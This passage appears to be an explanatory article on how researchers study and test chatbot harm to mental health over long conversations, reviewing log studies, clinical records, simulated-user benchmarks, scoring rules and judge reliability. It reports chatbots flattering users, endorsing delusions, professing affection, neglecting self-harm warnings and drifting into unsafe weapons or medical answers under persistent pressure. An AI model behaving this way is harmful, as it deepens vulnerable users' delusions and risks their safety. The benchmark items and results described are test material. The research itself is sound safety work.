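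Some harms may leave no trace in the wording of a chat. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety in mental health, lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop without any overtly unsafe message. None of the 28 codes measures sleep or hours of use. Timestamps in some of the logs could roughly indicate both, but they can't show whether the user had stopped seeing friends.

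### What is missing without a comparison group

All 19 participants had reported harm, and nobody has applied the same codes to a matched group of heavy users who were not harmed. If chatbots also praise unharmed users in 65% of their messages, then praise alone can't explain why these 19 became deluded. Moore and colleagues therefore warn against using their codes to tell delusional conversations from others.

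The participants may also have differed from other users before they opened a chatbot. According to the LLM judge, 15 of the 19 referred at least five times to having a mental disorder, counting self-diagnoses, and 16 said at least five times that they felt alone or cut off. The logs don't include medical records, so they don't show which participants were already ill. The analysis may also have left out replies that users read and were affected by. When a user asks ChatGPT to regenerate a reply, the export file keeps both versions on separate branches, but the researchers analysed only one branch.

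Some evidence of harm comes from patient records rather than chat logs. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Two researchers read the matching notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The largest group, 11 people, had delusions, and others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

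Dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give the risk. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they will have missed cases, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, expects there are far more. The count could also be too high, because a note that a patient discussed his delusions with ChatGPT doesn't show that he would have been better off without it. The researchers accept that their study does not establish causation.

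*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* comes closer to comparing harmed users with unharmed ones. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", a media label and not a diagnosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent effect on their illness, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. In the first group, 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups.

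The raters also classified AI's role in each delusion as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. These categories match a typology by the psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues, which the Harvard Gazette's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026) describes. In the "AI psychosis" group, the raters classified AI as an amplifier for 64.3% of patients, meaning they thought the chatbot had made an existing problem worse.

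That fits the feedback theories, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The raters formed the groups by reading what clinicians had written about AI's role, so they had decided whom AI had harmed before they compared anyone. The 17 neutral users also had psychosis, so the comparison doesn't include healthy people who use chatbots heavily. Most of the "AI psychosis" cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and that model's sycophancy might be the reason. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to hear about the problem.

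Interviews can recover some of what happened outside the chat. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on grand theories. Some publicised their work or applied for patents, and the consequences included lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Participants also described rejecting concerns raised by their families and others around them, which a transcript contains only if the user types them in.

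Many of the interviewees had also donated logs to the log study, so their accounts don't independently confirm it. People looking back on a painful episode may also see a clearer path into it than there was at the time. Still, the gradual change of purpose the interviewees describe matches several of the logs, including those that began with career advice and a screenplay.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that reports of AI-associated psychosis can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen the illness. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Dated medical notes could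 help show whether a patient's symptoms began before or after the heavy chatbot use.

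## How do evaluators test long conversations?

The logs record what a few chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, said to 19 people. They can't show how a newer model would have responded to the same people, and it would be unethical to let vulnerable users talk to one for weeks to find out. Test conversations are therefore built by evaluators, who differ mainly in how much of each conversation they fix in advance.

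| Design | Fixed in advance | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a real history | Every earlier message from both sides | The model's next reply |
| Simulated user | The user's character, circumstances and aim | What both sides write, for up to 20 exchanges |
| One request pursued at length | The opening request and the user's aim | What both sides write, for about 50 exchanges |

An exchange is a user's message and the reply to it. Fixing more of the conversation in advance makes models easier to compare, because they all face the same situation, but it also makes the test less like the conversation a particular model would really have had.

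### Replaying real histories

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) reused the logs of 18 of the 19 people. They cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours from the log study, they picked up to 50 stretches in which the original chatbot had clearly shown that behaviour. This gave them 589 different histories.

Suppose a history contains ten user messages. The model under test receives the first one and writes a reply, which an LLM judge scores. It then receives the first user message, the original chatbot's reply and the second user message, and writes another reply. This continues until the model has answered all ten messages, without its own replies ever being added to the conversation.

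When the office manager said she couldn't fit the trial around her job, a more careful chatbot might have told her not to resign before anyone had paid for a meal. She might have listened and never asked for the letter. In a replay, she still asks for it, and the reply above her request is still the original list of options. DelusionEval therefore measures how a model tends to answer at each point in a recorded conversation, not how the conversation would have gone if that model had written every reply.

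Replaying a recorded conversation can make a model look worse or better than it is. The replay doesn't show that a careful model would have prevented a spiral, and it tests the model at points the conversation might never have reached. It also discards any small distortions the model adds, so the test misses their effects on later turns.

The next table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour, within the histories chosen for that behaviour:

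| Model | Praised the user | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 97.9% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 88.6% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
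| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

Comparing each model with the top row would overstate its improvement. The researchers chose histories in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt will look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when the researchers reran it on the same histories, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because of how the histories were chosen. They add that the original chatbots may have had instructions, memory or earlier context that the replay lacks. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 1.2% with GPT-4o's rerun rate of 36.7%, and the improvement is still large.

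Praise has declined much less than endorsement of delusions. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion but still praised the user in 62% of its replies. Much of this praise is harmless. One reply counted as praise, for example, congratulates a user on thirty days of sobriety. But praise could also do harm as it accumulates, and a model can stop endorsing delusions without much reducing that risk.

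Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were not reliably safer. When a user claimed to have promised to make the chatbot feel things, the small GPT-5.4 mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the full GPT-5.4 agreed that the user had succeeded. More reasoning made no statistically clear difference for GPT-5.4. The larger Qwen model's written reasoning suggests one way reasoning can fail. The model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient, then treated the conversation as a story in which it was "alive". The smallest Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions or returned affection, but it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

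The researchers tested the effect of length only on GPT-5.4, by placing up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each history. The model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with no added messages and in 41.1% with 350. These failures are omissions, since GPT-5.4 never encouraged self-harm in the main test. Not all of them are errors, because the test scores a reply to every user message in a chosen history, including any about other subjects.

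The two percentages also come from different sets of histories. Histories near the start of a conversation don't have 350 messages before them, so the longer test excludes them. The self-harm histories came from only six people to begin with, and the ones that remain may be harder. Moore and colleagues repeated the comparison for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, using the same histories throughout, but they report no such check for self-harm.

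A separate regression controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4. It had no clear effect on sycophancy or on encouraging harm. This suggests that a model in a long conversation does more than copy earlier bad replies, although the regression doesn't remove the problem of changing histories.

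The main test probably misses some effects of conversation history too. The researchers preferred stretches that made sense without the earlier conversation because they considered these more informative. That choice makes the test less likely to include cases of hidden context, where the danger depends on much earlier messages.

Replay is better suited to testing recovery, where it's no drawback that the model didn't write the earlier replies. In *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025), Anthropic describes a similar test, which it calls "prefilling". It uses real conversations about mental health and suicide that users had shared through a feedback button to see whether Claude can correct its course after a conversation has already become worrying.

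### Letting the conversation develop

Evaluators can use a simulated user that reacts to what the chatbot says. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky action. The test, SIM-VAIL, ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten exchanges. An LLM judge rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

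Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating, 1.02. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because one Claude model had played the user and another had judged the conversations, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its rating rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania and least concerning when the user had OCD. Simulated users in good mental health who had the same six aims received significantly safer replies.

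Conversations became more concerning as they went on, fastest for mania and psychosis. Individual conversations followed four typical paths: they stayed safe throughout, worsened gradually, went wrong soon after the first reply and did not recover, or worsened and then recovered.

Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that such harm emerges across a conversation and is largely invisible to filters that check single replies. Their scores support the first claim better than the second. The judge that rated individual replies saw only the reply and the user message just before it, so a rising score means that later replies look worse on their own, which is drift. The average of these turn-level scores closely tracked the conversation-level score, with a correlation of 0.87. If many conversations had been harmful as a whole despite containing only innocent-looking replies, the two scores should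 have diverged more often.

Part of the rise may also come from the simulated user, which was told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a failure. The judge's ratings are uncertain too. When 27 doctors rated single exchanges from the test, their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The judge's ratings therefore match a doctor's about as well as another doctor's would, but doctors evidently disagree a good deal about which replies are concerning.

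*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) covers many more situations with shorter conversations. The researchers collected 809 behaviours, 460 desirable and 349 undesirable, from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. They wrote three scenarios for each behaviour, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ran each version with ten models. This produced 48,540 conversations of at most six exchanges.

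Claude Sonnet 5 plays the simulated user and follows a plan that schedules certain moves, such as mentioning a deadline in the third message, but otherwise responds freely. The plan makes runs easier to compare. When the researchers repeated conversations with scheduled moves, pairs of runs differed 6.1% of the time in whether they had covered the planned test points, compared with 18.9% without scheduled moves.

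On average, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable one in 53.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on both measures (75.1% and 68.4%), and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst (59.2% and 29.8%). Claude Opus 5 scored 71.5% and 59.8%. The models performed worst at supporting learning and at leaving decisions to the user.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues take the gap between the two averages to mean that models are better at helping than at avoiding harm. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The judge decides whether a behaviour occurred anywhere in the conversation, so one good reply out of six can be enough to pass on a desirable behaviour, and one bad reply can be enough to fail on an undesirable one. Longer conversations would then widen the gap even if reply quality stayed the same. The judge had rules for weighing contradictory replies, which may reduce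 this effect.

One ImpactBench conversation resembles the office manager's. A simulated user was choosing between a stable but stagnant job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested a way to weigh the options and asked about money and career growth. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and the model told them to turn down the offer. When the user challenged this, the model admitted it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. Someone who read only the first or last reply would have found no problem. Unlike the office manager's conversation, though, this one contains a single reply that a reviewer can identify as the problem.

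### Are simulated users realistic?

Experts who read simulated conversations mostly find the users believable. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the simulated user messages as broadly plausible or genuine, and ImpactBench's own experts rated 81% of its simulated users as somewhat or very realistic. But judging conversations one at a time has the same weakness as judging replies one at a time, because each simulated user might be believable even if the group as a whole behaves unlike real users.

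Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated conversations as whole groups in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They took about 1,000 real conversations in which people had worked on a task with a chatbot, and wrote a short description of each task. Seven user simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. Six were general-purpose models instructed to act as users, and the seventh, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages.

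The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six instructed models averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users generally gave much more positive feedback, expressed joy more often, and disclosed more about their relationships, their past and their plans. UserLM came closer to real behaviour. About 7% of its feedback labels would have to change to match real users' mix of feedback, compared with 25–45% for the others. Some of that advantage may exist because UserLM's training data and the real conversations in the test partly came from the same collection.

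Liu and colleagues warn that testing with such easy simulated users could make chatbots look better than they are. Disclosure matters most when important context is hidden from the chatbot. A real person may have mentioned her bipolar disorder only once, a month earlier, or never. A simulated user with the same diagnosis in her instructions is likely to bring it up during the test, giving the chatbot a chance to respond to it that it might not get in practice.

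SIM-VAIL and ImpactBench also have a bias in the opposite direction, because they instruct their simulated users to provoke failures. ImpactBench's experts judged the pressure on the chatbot to be significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they reviewed. Nobody has measured which bias is larger, so the failure rates are poor estimates of what ordinary users experience. Comparisons between models tested with the same simulated users are more reliable. The evidence on realism is also limited, because Liu and colleagues studied task-based conversations, such as travel planning and job applications, and only 62 concerned mental health.

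*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) describes a simulated user who finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting with GPT-5 while reporting being in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. GPT-5 went along with the story. A real person would probably have stopped chatting. A simulated user also cannot resign from a job or hold beliefs after the test ends, so these experiments can measure what a chatbot says but not whether it would have harmed anyone.

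### One request over a hundred turns

Salmani and Lewis gave up variety to test much longer conversations. They used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the original aim. Llama Guard 4, a classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

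In the short version, the user and the chatbot took turns writing two alternative messages at each step, and the researchers followed every combination, which gave 2¹¹, or 2,048, paths after eleven steps. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. The number of paths doubles with each step, so this method can't go much further. For the long version, they followed 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request, up to depth 101. Depth counts the messages after the opening request, so depth 101 is the chatbot's 51st reply.

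| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, two-thirds to three-quarters of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply (author's calculation), so a test with six exchanges would have revealed most of it. The decline continued more slowly over the next 45 replies. This somewhat weakens the case for very long tests, at least for models like these under this kind of pressure.

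By the 51st reply the user has also repeated the aim many times, and the model may be continuing earlier unsafe replies in its context. Salmani and Lewis found that the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe later in the conversation, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history matters as well as the latest message. But they point out that a follow-up that looks harmless can still serve the harmful aim. A classifier that uses the conversation as context may also rate late replies as less safe because of what came before them.

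The experiment used two requests, one classifier and three fairly small models, so it shows that safety can collapse when a user persists, but not how often it does or whether the largest commercial models behave the same way. Its user is also hostile throughout, unlike the office manager. Most importantly, it measures drift into replies that are unsafe on their own, each of which the classifier could in principle have stopped. A conversation in which harmless replies added up to harm would have been scored 100% safe at every depth.

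### Testing the model and testing the product

Most of these experiments use software to send messages directly to the model through an application programming interface (API). Ordinary users open an app or a website, where the developer may add instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis and colleagues measured how much this difference matters for ChatGPT. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 14 opening situations involving conspiracy theories, psychosis, mania and pseudoscience. Each model went through every situation once in the ChatGPT interface and once through the API, which made 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Research assistants copied the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand, and two people graded every reply for behaviours such as flattery, pushback and referral to outside help.

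GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, measured by the frequency and strength of negative behaviours. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the interface. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the interface, though the difference was smaller. An API test can therefore overstate one model's bad behaviour and understate another's, so no single correction would fix both results.

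Within the interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5, which still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth exchange and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation continued. GPT-4o's decline is the more worrying pattern, and a total for the whole conversation would not show it.

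Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with an August run of the benchmark they had based their test on. In August, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by about ten to one. In October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. The study is small, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, but a reversal of that size is hard to attribute to grading. If a developer keeps updating a model, an evaluation of it may be out of date within weeks.

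Developers can test their models before release and in the finished product, and they publish some of the results in reports called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's behaviour over several turns was similar to that of Opus 4.8, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable in conversations about reducing the harm of risky behaviour. The model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, than through the API without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. This was true of both single requests and longer conversations.

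In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that some replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse than in earlier models, and says it largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. A company that builds its own chatbot on the API with its own system prompt would not automatically get that correction. Independent tests through the API may therefore reveal a weakness that people seldom encounter on claude.ai but do encounter in other products.

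Results for single requests don't always predict results for conversations. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, yet did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm, it judged Claude Opus 4.5's responses appropriate in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own models, and reviewers know what to look for in conversations about suicide. A test for harm like the office manager's would have to begin with an ordinary request about a meal business and contain no obvious danger for the judge to find.

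Stored memory is the hardest part of a consumer chatbot to reproduce. DelusionEval's replays and SIM-VAIL's API conversations lacked it, and the interface audit used temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next. A realistic test of the office manager's case would need two sessions linked only by a saved note.

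## How should a whole conversation be scored?

SIM-VAIL and most similar tests score each reply, so evaluators still have to combine the scores into a verdict on the whole conversation. The rule they choose can reverse that verdict. Suppose a judge rates replies on SIM-VAIL's 1-to-10 scale of concern, with an alarm threshold of 7. One conversation has nine replies that score 1 and one that scores 8. Another has ten replies that each score 4.

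| Rule | Nine 1s and one 8 | Ten 4s |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.7 | 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 40 |
| Slope (average change per reply) | −0.38 to +0.38, depending on where the 8 falls | 0 |
| Time until a reply reaches 7 | Wherever the 8 falls | Never |

The maximum flags only the first conversation, although the second's mean and sum are more than twice as high. Which conversation is worse depends on the kind of harm. A single reply is enough if it tells someone how to hurt herself, but ten mildly flattering replies may do more than one gushing reply to convince someone that an untested plan will work.

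Most of these rules give odd results as conversations get longer. One 8 among ninety-nine 1s gives a mean of only 1.07. Forty replies that all score 1 have the same sum as the ten 4s, so on this scale the sum penalises long conversations. With the maximum, each extra reply gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless conversation by mistake. If a judge wrongly gives 7 or more to 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless conversations with ten replies and 63% of those with a hundred (author's calculation).

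The slope of the scores depends on where the conversation stops. In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user ended the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had clearly failed, so many conversations finished on a bad reply and their scores would tend to slope upwards.

Evaluators often score a conversation by its worst reply anyway. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing chatbots over several turns, does so by default but offers other rules. Weilnhammer and colleagues also recorded when each conversation first reached 7, its "inflection point". This distinguishes a chatbot that fails on its second reply from one that fails on its ninth, and shows where a safeguard should have taken effect.

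Two further approaches don't combine reply scores. One measures the change in the user's state by comparing early messages with late ones. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted user messages into five categories, including distress, requests for help and statements of significant belief. They did this to study how chatbots respond to each category, but the same labels could show how a user changes. The office manager began by asking whether to sell meals and ended by asking for a resignation letter. But her messages would look much the same if she had planned carefully and was right to leave.

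The other approach is for a person or an LLM judge to read the full transcript and give a single verdict.

### Which patterns each rule catches

The next table assumes that the judge scores each reply without seeing the earlier conversation.

| Rule | Accumulation | Hidden context | Drift | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, or time until 7 | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Mean | Catches if most replies score slightly high | Misses | Can dilute a late failure | Misses |
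| Sum | As for the mean, but also flags long harmless chats | Misses | Catches if bad replies continue | Misses |
| Slope | Misses if scores stay level | Misses | Catches a steady decline | Misses |
| Change in the user's state | Catches if her messages show it | Catches if her messages show it | Catches if her messages show it | Catches if her messages show it |
| Full reading | Can catch | Catches if the reader also has the earlier sessions | Catches | Can catch if the reader looks for what is missing |

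The ten 4s are a favourable case for the mean, because the judge saw something slightly wrong in every reply. If the office manager's seven replies all score 1, no way of combining the scores can distinguish her conversation from a harmless one. Giving the judge more history solves hidden context under any of the rules. Omission is harder to solve, because the judge needs some idea of what a good adviser would have said and by when.

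*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a compromise for conversations in which every exchange stays below the alarm threshold but the session as a whole becomes unsafe. Its system updates three measures after each turn: how far the conversation's meaning has drifted, how much sensitive information has built up, and how the chatbot's compliance is changing. The second measure is useful when a user collects dangerous instructions in pieces, but it would do little in the case of the office manager, who never asked for anything sensitive.

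No single rule covers all four patterns well. The best approach is probably to use the highest single-reply score for replies that are dangerous in themselves and a reading of the whole conversation for harm that builds up slowly, while keeping the individual scores to show where to look.

### Conversations that begin well

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the maximum rule to real conversations. They searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for chats of two to five exchanges in which the first reply was clean but a later one broke one of nine rules of social behaviour. The rules forbid, for example, unsolicited flattery, claims to have feelings, and hooks that keep the user talking. The search produced 229 conversations and 728 checks, each pairing a conversation with a rule that a chatbot might break in it.

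Sixteen models then answered every user message, with ChatGPT's original replies as the earlier context. A model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule. The table compares these results with a separate test on 969 opening messages:

| Model | Opening messages with at least one violation | Conversations with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 32.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.7% | 47.2% |
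| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.3% |

All 15 models that took both tests did worse on whole conversations. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the maximum rule, since a model that writes more replies has more chances to commit a violation. They chose the conversations because ChatGPT had misbehaved in them, so the percentages don't show how often violations occur in ordinary use.

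The change in ranking is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 had the sixth-lowest violation rate on opening messages but only the 14th-lowest on whole conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech much more often in the latter. A buyer who relied on the opening-message test would have misjudged how the model compares with others over a whole conversation.

In another experiment, three older models continued conversations with a simulated user for three more exchanges. Models whose first reply had broken a rule broke it again 82.4% of the time, compared with 45.9% for those whose first reply was clean. A clean first reply is therefore only weak evidence that later replies will follow the rule.

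EUDAIMONIA's judge checks one reply at a time for a fault, with the earlier conversation as context. The test can therefore find a fault that appears late in a conversation, but not harm that builds up over replies that are each acceptable. Huang and colleagues do not claim that any single violation harms a user.

### Do raters agree about whole conversations?

A full reading is useful only if different readers reach similar verdicts. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, had five psychologists label the user's messages in 662 simulated conversations as safe or as showing a risk of self-harm or harm to others. A conversation counted as risky if any message did. The psychologists agreed more about whole conversations (0.79 on a scale like Cohen's kappa) than about single messages (0.60).

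That comparison depends on the statistic. A second measure, which allows for chance differently, gave 0.80 for conversations and 0.88 for messages. Most messages are safe, so raters easily agree about most of them, and the two measures count that agreement differently. The psychologists' judgments of when the risk began are easier to interpret. They show that people can agree that a conversation became dangerous without agreeing when. When at least two psychologists considered a conversation unsafe, they picked the same message as the start of the risk 61% of the time and were more than one message apart 25% of the time.

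The psychologists agreed much less about the chatbot. Their agreement score was 0.43 for whether it had responded to the danger appropriately and 0.30 for whether it had preserved the rapport. This is a problem because attributing harm requires judging the chatbot's conduct, not just the user's distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. Clinicians who rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time.

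LLM judges can match people on whole conversations when the question is narrow. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), GPT-5 gave pass or fail verdicts on 37 conversations and scored 0.97 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.94 for human raters. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, found more agreement between people and an LLM judge on whether a task had succeeded (0.68) than on the quality of the dialogue (0.53). Judging whether a chatbot encouraged someone too much is more like judging the quality of the dialogue.

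In the SIM-VAIL study, a psychiatrist scored a third of the 810 conversations as wholes, and his agreement with the LLM judge was 0.73. Two LLM judges from different companies agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.91. These numbers are encouraging, but the psychiatrist helped design the study and presumably shared its idea of what counts as concerning. Two models may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

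Scoring flattery is especially hard to automate. Human raters in the EUDAIMONIA study agreed with each other on 90% of the replies they checked for it, while three LLM judges agreed with the humans on only 65–70%. Judges also differ in strictness. GPT-5.4 found engagement hooks in 79% of the relevant replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49%. The judges still ranked the models almost identically, so rankings from one judge are fairly safe to use. A failure rate, however, is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

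How many earlier turns a judge needs to see depends on what it is rating. Chu and colleagues gave their judge up to four earlier turns, and its labels stayed stable with up to 8, 12 or 16. Replacing the judge with a different model changed about a quarter of the labels for chatbot replies. Those labels describe the kind of reply, such as advice or a follow-up question, which a reader can usually tell from the reply itself. Risk ratings depend more on earlier turns, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found for health conversations.

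Earlier turns can also sway a judge that should ignore them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Temkit in which positive or negative earlier turns shifted 12 models' judgements of an unchanged item. The effect was largest when a model was unsure. A judge that has just read fifty friendly messages might therefore be more lenient towards the next one. Evaluators can test for this by scoring the same reply with its real history and with a neutral summary of the facts.

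### Hiding the outcome

The forecast the office manager received was correct arithmetic with its main assumption clearly stated, but it looks careless to a reader who knows she ended up with eleven customers and no savings. Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites experiments going back to Fischhoff's in 1975, in which people who had learned an outcome overestimated how likely it had been beforehand. It also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found shifts consistent with hindsight when language models compared patients' clinical timelines.

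These experiments measured estimates of probability, not criticism of a chatbot's replies, but the two are closely related because a reply seems worse if the harm that followed seems to have been easy to foresee.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is safer than telling them to disregard it. The instruction is the simplest remedy, but reviewers who know the outcome may still be influenced by it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined a related bias, in which a judge's new score moves towards an earlier score left in view. The researchers tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

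In practice, someone would cut the transcript before the outcome appears and mix it with transcripts of similar length and subject from people who came to no harm. If reviewers object just as often to the replies in the harmless conversations, their objections can't be used to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. EUDAIMONIA partly does this, since its judge sees nothing after the reply it is scoring. The study of 19 harmed users lacked this safeguard because its own researchers checked the labels.

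Blinding will sometimes fail because a user's last messages reveal what is about to happen. Reviewers can reduce the problem by recording a score for each reply before they read the next message.

### Screening for rare harm

A rule that works well on test conversations can perform badly on a live service, where harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it will flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

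Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal (author's calculations, per 100,000 conversations):

| Harmful conversations | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 99% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 99.9% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 99% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
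| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 85% | 92 | 14,985 | 0.6% |

The last row uses the figures that Areias and colleagues report for a detector built by their company, Sword Health. Its specificity would probably be higher on a general chatbot, because even the safe conversations in their test drew on real accounts of mental health problems, while most people ask about recipes or spreadsheets. The detector flagged only 57% of the individual messages that the psychologists considered risky. It usually flagged the danger eventually, but in a fifth of unsafe conversations it did so at least two turns late, and a score for the whole conversation doesn't show that delay.

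A second check helps. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 90% of the conversations flagged by both would be harmful, but ten of the hundred harmful ones would be missed instead of five. Two checks that read the same text will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

A rate of about one in a thousand is realistic for some warning signs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These are percentages of users rather than conversations, and they count people in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand healthy users would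 produce a rate of 0.1% even if no user had symptoms, which is more than the 0.07% estimated for psychosis or mania.

### What developers say they monitor

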